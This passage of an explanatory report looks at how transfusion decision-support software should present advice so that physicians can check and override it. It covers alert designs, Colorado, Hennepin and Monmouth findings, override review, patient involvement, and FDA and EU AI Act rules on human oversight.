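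The software should show missing information on its own line, because "no bleeding" could mean that a nurse checked and found none or that nobody recorded anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software show the clinician which inputs are missing, corrupted or unexpected. A physician who reads "chest pain: not recorded today" can then ask the patient.

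Most of the Colorado testers thought the text on the order form was a generic recommendation, although the software had tailored it to the patient's hemoglobin. So the designers cut text and moved the patient's own result to a more prominent place.

### One heart attack patient on two screens

Suppose a 66-year-old man is in the hospital two days after a heart attack, with a hemoglobin of 8.4 g/dL. His physician orders one unit of red cells, and software with a threshold of 8 displays this:

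```
DO NOT TRANSFUSE
[Cancel order]   [Override]
```

The physician cannot tell whether the software took the patient's heart attack into account or which hemoglobin result it used. If she cancels the transfusion, she departs from AABB's 2025 advice for such patients, perhaps without knowing it. If she overrides the software's recommendation, the hospital learns only that she disagreed.

Here is a version she can check and contest:

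```
Your reason: recent heart attack

Hemoglobin     8.4 g/dL  today, 06:10
               8.9       yesterday
               9.7       on admission
Heart attack   diagnosis entered 2 days ago  [open note]
Bleeding       none recorded since admission
Not recorded   chest pain today, fluid balance, patient's wishes

In 2025, the AABB conditionally recommended, based on low-certainty evidence, transfusing patients after an acute heart attack when their hemoglobin is below 10 g/dL. Trial estimates range from 26 fewer to 6 more deaths per 1,000 patients than with a lower threshold. Patients should be monitored for fluid overload.

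Options   - one unit, then reassess
          - wait; recheck hemoglobin and symptoms
[A fact is wrong]   [Continue without advice]
```

The physician might find from the note that someone had copied the diagnosis from a heart attack five years ago. Once she corrects it, the software can apply the hemoglobin threshold of 8 g/dL for existing cardiovascular disease, and the guidance then leans against transfusion. Or she might find the patient breathless, with fluid in his lungs, and decide to wait for a reason that the record didn't include. The drop in hemoglobin from 9.7 to 8.4 is also a reason to look for bleeding, since heart attack patients usually receive drugs that hinder clotting.

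The longer screen takes perhaps half a minute to read. That is worthwhile for a stable patient when the evidence is divided, but a physician who sees such a screen twenty times a week will stop reading it carefully. It also doesn't guarantee a better decision, since explanations have not reliably helped physicians spot bad advice, but it does give her an explanation she can check for errors.

### Text, interruption and a second opinion

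The 14 Colorado testers worked through a case with instructions to order a transfusion against the guidelines. All of them noticed the pop-up, but only 57% noticed the text on the form. Eight preferred the pop-up, and three preferred each of the two other versions. The testers expected the pop-up to become a nuisance once they had learned the rule, and they wanted to be able to correct the order inside it. Allowing this seems worthwhile in every such system, because it makes following the advice as easy as overriding it.

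Before the trial, the designers made the in-line text easier to see, so that the trial would test interruption rather than visibility. The interim finding of no significant difference between the arms fits the idea that clinicians need to notice the guideline but do not need to be interrupted by it. The user testing is weak evidence of what happens on a ward, because people read a screen more carefully when a researcher is watching, and most of the testers were advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), not physicians.

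Mandatory review by a second clinician is a much stricter check. The physician can explain reasons that no menu lists, but the colleague has not examined the patient, and the patient has to wait. Monmouth dropped the requirement because of such delays. Reviewing 200 orders a month at ten minutes each would also take about 33 hours of a specialist's time a month, some of it overnight. NYU reserves review for severe shortages and unusual requests. The order slip sent to the blood bank includes the patient's laboratory value, so staff can screen these orders before releasing blood.

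### Uncertainty and silence

When a model abstains because its evidence is weak, the screen should show that it abstained. If the screen stays blank, a physician may assume that the software checked the order and found nothing wrong. A message such as "No recommendation: too few similar patients in the data" prevents that mistake, and the facts about the patient can still appear below it. Any estimate the model gives should appear with its range. "Survival +3 percentage points" looks like a reason to transfuse, but adding the range, "+3 (−4 to +10)", shows that the data don't establish whether transfusion would raise or lower survival.

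The drawback of abstaining is that physicians get the least help in the cases they find hardest. If a tool abstains most of the time, they may also stop looking at it.

General disclaimers are a poor substitute for warnings about specific patients. Children's Hospital and Health System's *Blood Utilization Clinical Guideline* (2025) states that patients who meet its criteria do not necessarily need blood, and that patients who do not meet them may need it. This is correct and leaves the decision with the physician, but because it applies equally to every patient, it cannot alert her to an unusual case.

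### One unit, then another look

Preselecting one unit is a mild intervention, since anyone who wants two can order two. Hennepin's redesign encouraged single units with text on the form and displayed the last hemoglobin. McKinney and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after:

| Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit orders | 1,122 | 1,771 |
| Two-unit orders | 2,254 | 1,482 |
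| Units charged per day | 15.68 | 13.53 |
| Repeat orders within 8 hours, per day | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average hemoglobin before the order (g/dL) | 7.46 | 7.45 |

Physicians placed almost as many orders as before, at the same average hemoglobin, but for fewer units. The form seems to have changed the dose more than the decision to transfuse, although the share of orders placed at hemoglobin levels above 7 g/dL dropped from 50.7% to 43.9%. Repeat orders within eight hours stayed level, which suggests that physicians were not just ordering the second unit separately. An order placed the next morning would fall outside that window, but units charged fell 14%, so later orders did not cancel out the reduction.

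Part of the change would probably have happened anyway. The ratio of one-unit to two-unit orders had already risen from 0.34 to 0.50 in the year before the redesign, and the hospital was teaching its residents to consider single units. But the ratio jumped to 1.20 at the time of the redesign, which is hard to explain by gradual education.

The Wisconsin calculator calculates the dose from the target hemoglobin that the clinician selects. If each unit adds 1 g/dL, a patient at 7.6 needs one unit to reach 8.5 and two to reach 9.5. Choosing the target is a medical judgment, so the software should not fill it in. Connor and colleagues found that single-unit transfusions increased after the hospital introduced the calculator and a one-unit default.

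Starting with one unit takes longer when a patient turns out to need two, because someone has to repeat the hemoglobin test, place another order and fetch another bag. For a stable patient, this delay is intentional. The software can shorten it by prompting for the repeat test as soon as the first unit finishes and displaying the result on the next order.

### Emergencies and automatic orders

Several design choices that help with a stable patient are dangerous in a hemorrhage. The Colorado testers worried that a pop-up would delay blood in an emergency. The simplest protection is a separate emergency order that shows no advice.

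Physicians can also use a bypass to avoid the software's questions when there is no emergency. At Hennepin, physicians gave acute hemorrhage as the reason for a growing share of orders in each year of the study, including one-unit orders. They may have been recording bleeding more accurately, or some may have learned that choosing "hemorrhage" let them skip the questions. A hospital can find out which afterward, without delaying anyone, by checking whether these patients' hemoglobin fell or whether they needed more blood.

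Software should not place or cancel a transfusion order on its own. A model that ordered blood whenever its predicted probability of transfusion passed 80% would be treating patients based on the hospital's past habits. Automatic cancellation could be worse, because a physician who was called away before answering an alert may believe that blood is coming after the order has been canceled.

The hospital in the Colorado testing requires separate orders to prepare blood and to transfuse it. The designers left the transfuse order unticked so that clinicians would stop and think, but several overlooked it and believed they had ordered a transfusion. One clinician said that in a hurry "it wouldn't be until half an hour down the road" that someone pointed out the missing order.

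The designers then ticked the box by default. Clinicians still have to sign the order, but one who only wants blood on standby can now order a transfusion by mistake. This is probably less dangerous than a missed order, because a nurse or the patient can question an unexpected bag of blood, while nobody may notice one that never arrives. An unsigned order should stay visible as unfinished until the physician completes or removes it.

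### Overrides as reports of faults

Each override is either a physician's mistake or a fault in the tool, and a hospital cannot tell which without reviewing it. In its email to clinicians, NYU encourages honest answers. It asks them to "fully embrace the fact that clinical situations arise" that the listed reasons do not cover, and to describe those situations in a comment. It says the purpose is to understand the hospital's transfusion practices "in aggregate".

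Suppose a committee reviews 200 overrides from one month. Physicians cited the stem cell service's protocol in 50, mentioned an upcoming procedure in 60, and gave no reason in 90. The committee can ask the stem cell service for its evidence, then change either the alert or the protocol. It can teach the physicians who mentioned procedures that blood given in advance rarely helps. The 90 overrides without a reason suggest that the menu lacks an option physicians need, or that they have stopped reading it. In Birmingham, a review like this could have shown within weeks that the software was flagging prescriptions that followed the hospital's own guideline. Prochaska and Czako also recommend frequent review of these tools against the latest guidelines.

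Ranking physicians by their overrides would make the override data inaccurate, since anyone who fears a bad rank will choose a safer reason than the true one. The rankings would also be unreliable. If 6 of a physician's 20 overrides were unjustified, her true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

Still, it is useful to discuss individual orders with the people who placed them. In Tennessee, most of the improvement followed a year of education that included data on physicians' own ordering. Private feedback on particular cases keeps much of that benefit. Red-cell transfusions fell by 25% in a year at Friedman's hospital, which emails such feedback. But the hospital also merged with a larger system, replaced its software and lowered its transfusion threshold from 8 to 7 g/dL around the same time, and the pandemic began shortly afterward, so nobody can say how much the emails contributed.

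### The patient's part in the decision

Glance and colleagues built an app for obstetricians at Kettering Health in Ohio who wanted help discussing the risk of transfusion with women before labor. The physician enters the planned mode of delivery, whether labor will be induced, and the reason for any cesarean. The app displays a low, moderate or high risk of transfusion, along with the factors that most influence the model.

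Discussing transfusion early is a good idea, because a woman who is hemorrhaging has no time to think about whether she would accept blood. However, the model is not yet accurate enough to guide that discussion. At the chosen threshold, it identified 96% of the women who received blood but correctly cleared only 25% of the others. If those rates held for 1,000 ordinary mothers, 20 of whom receive blood, the model would flag about 754 women, and 19 of them would be transfused. A flagged woman's risk would be about 2.5%, compared with 2% for everyone. Telling three quarters of mothers that they are at raised risk would frighten many of them and give them almost no information.

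Patients may also read the app's predictions as causal. A woman who sees a lower risk for vaginal birth may conclude that avoiding a cesarean would protect her. But surgeons perform some cesareans because of conditions that themselves cause bleeding, such as a placenta that covers the cervix. This is another case of confounding by indication, and here the patient sees the confounded comparison herself. Glance and colleagues call the app a proof of concept and strongly recommend testing it elsewhere before clinical use.

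On a ward, the patient's part can be simpler. The physician could tell the 72-year-old woman with the new hip that trials offer no evidence that a transfusion would help someone like her at 7.6 g/dL, and ask whether she feels dizzy or breathless. The order form can have a field for her answer and her wishes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the entire blood transfusion process*, describe a system at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, that builds the consent form into the electronic workflow. This makes a missing form easy to spot, but a completed form is weak evidence that anyone explained the choice. Required fields also slow down orders in an emergency, so the bypass for hemorrhage should cover them too.

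### When protecting judgment protects overuse

Critics can object that these designs let physicians keep transfusing out of habit. Clinicians at Stanford proceeded after nearly every alert, and almost half of the transfusions that reviewers checked at Monmouth were unjustified. A patient who develops fluid overload from a unit he did not need does not benefit from his physician's freedom to order it. When dozens of trials agree, critics can fairly ask why a tired resident should be able to dismiss their findings with one click.

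One reply is that software can be firmer where the evidence is stronger. The Hangzhou system already does this for blood groups and products. If a physician requests a blood group that differs from the patient's recorded one, the system stops the request. If the blood bank wants to supply a different red-cell product from the one ordered, staff can go ahead after they consult the clinician and enter a reason. For orders like those in this account, a hospital might set the levels as follows:

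| Order | State of the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible blood group | Known to be dangerous | Block |
| Stable patient at 9.2 g/dL, no symptoms or heart disease | Many trials show no average benefit | Interrupt and require a reason |
| Two units, no bleeding | The first unit is often enough | Preselect one unit |
| New hip, 7.6 g/dL, no symptoms | No trial shows a benefit, but guidelines allow it | Text on the form |
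| Heart attack, 8.4 g/dL | Leans toward transfusion, uncertain | Facts and both options |
| Severe hemorrhage | Delay can kill | No interruption, review later |

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. Even strong evidence for a policy leaves uncertainty about an individual patient. Slightly more than half of the Monmouth transfusions were justified, so turning that alert into a block would have stopped more justified orders than unjustified ones. The system's firmest response to a hemoglobin value should therefore be to require a reason or, when there is time, a second opinion. Some physicians will type a reason and still transfuse out of habit. A hospital can find those cases in its override reviews, but only after the patient has received the blood.

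### The US test of independent review

Under US law, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the physician can check its advice. The federal statute, published on govinfo, excludes software for health professionals from the definition if, among other conditions, it lets them "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and they are not meant to rely primarily on it. Failing these conditions does not make a tool illegal, but it means that FDA can regulate the tool as a device, which may involve a review before it goes on the market.

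FDA explained how it applies the law in its guidance of January 29, 2026, which is not legally binding. To stay outside the definition, software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgment.
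- It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations herself.

The bare "do not transfuse" would fail the last criterion because it gives the physician no reasons to review. It is also a directive, and under FDA's reading directives do not meet the third criterion. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That exception would not apply to a heart attack patient with a hemoglobin of 8.4 g/dL, who has more than one reasonable option.

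The longer screen comes much closer to meeting the criteria. It names the guideline and its year, shows how the patient fits it, lists what is missing and offers a choice. FDA also recommends explaining in plain language how the developers built and tested the software. A few sentences would do for a threshold alert. A causal forest with 5,000 trees is harder to explain, but FDA accepts machine learning if clinicians can judge whether the data resemble their own patients and how well the model performed in testing.

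Some useful features could change a tool's legal status. The FDA considers repeated troponin results (a blood test for heart damage) over 24 hours to be a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack, but it accepts software that interprets a daily panel of blood tests and suggests fluids. A program that reads daily hemoglobin results looks more like the second case. One that analyzes results every few hours to detect bleeding could well be a device.

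The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its advice and automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that gives transfusion advice during a hemorrhage would therefore be a device. The National Law Review points out that many health care situations could count as time-critical. Ordering blood for a stable patient on a ward is probably not time-critical.

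The statute preserves FDA's authority over software used in "the manufacture and transfusion of blood" to help prevent disease. The regulation on such software, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Blood establishment computer software and accessories*, covers programs that identify ineligible donors, stop the release of unsuitable blood, test compatibility, or match patients with units at the bedside. FDA's *Product Classification* puts these programs in class II, the middle level of risk, and requires developers to notify the agency before marketing them. Advice on whether a patient needs blood is not on the list, so the four criteria probably govern it. But the word "transfusion" in the statute is broad, so a developer would be wise to ask FDA whether they do.

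### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Software is not exempt from the Act just because a physician can check it. An override button meets only some of these requirements, because a recommendation can be easy to dismiss but still hard to interpret, for example if the screen doesn't show which hemoglobin result the system used.

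According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, can fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. A machine-learning model that recommends transfusion for individual patients normally would. A simple alert with a cutoff set by people probably would not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by humans. The alert could still be a medical device under older EU law.

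These duties are not yet in force. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2, 2027, but in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III apply from December 2, 2027. The requirements could also change before they take effect, because the new regulation allows the Commission to limit those that overlap with equally protective product law.

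The same regulation relaxed a duty that affects oversight. Organizations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, a requirement that a short course can more easily satisfy. A hospital could comply and still have residents who do not know that a displayed "80%" is a forecast of what their colleagues would do.
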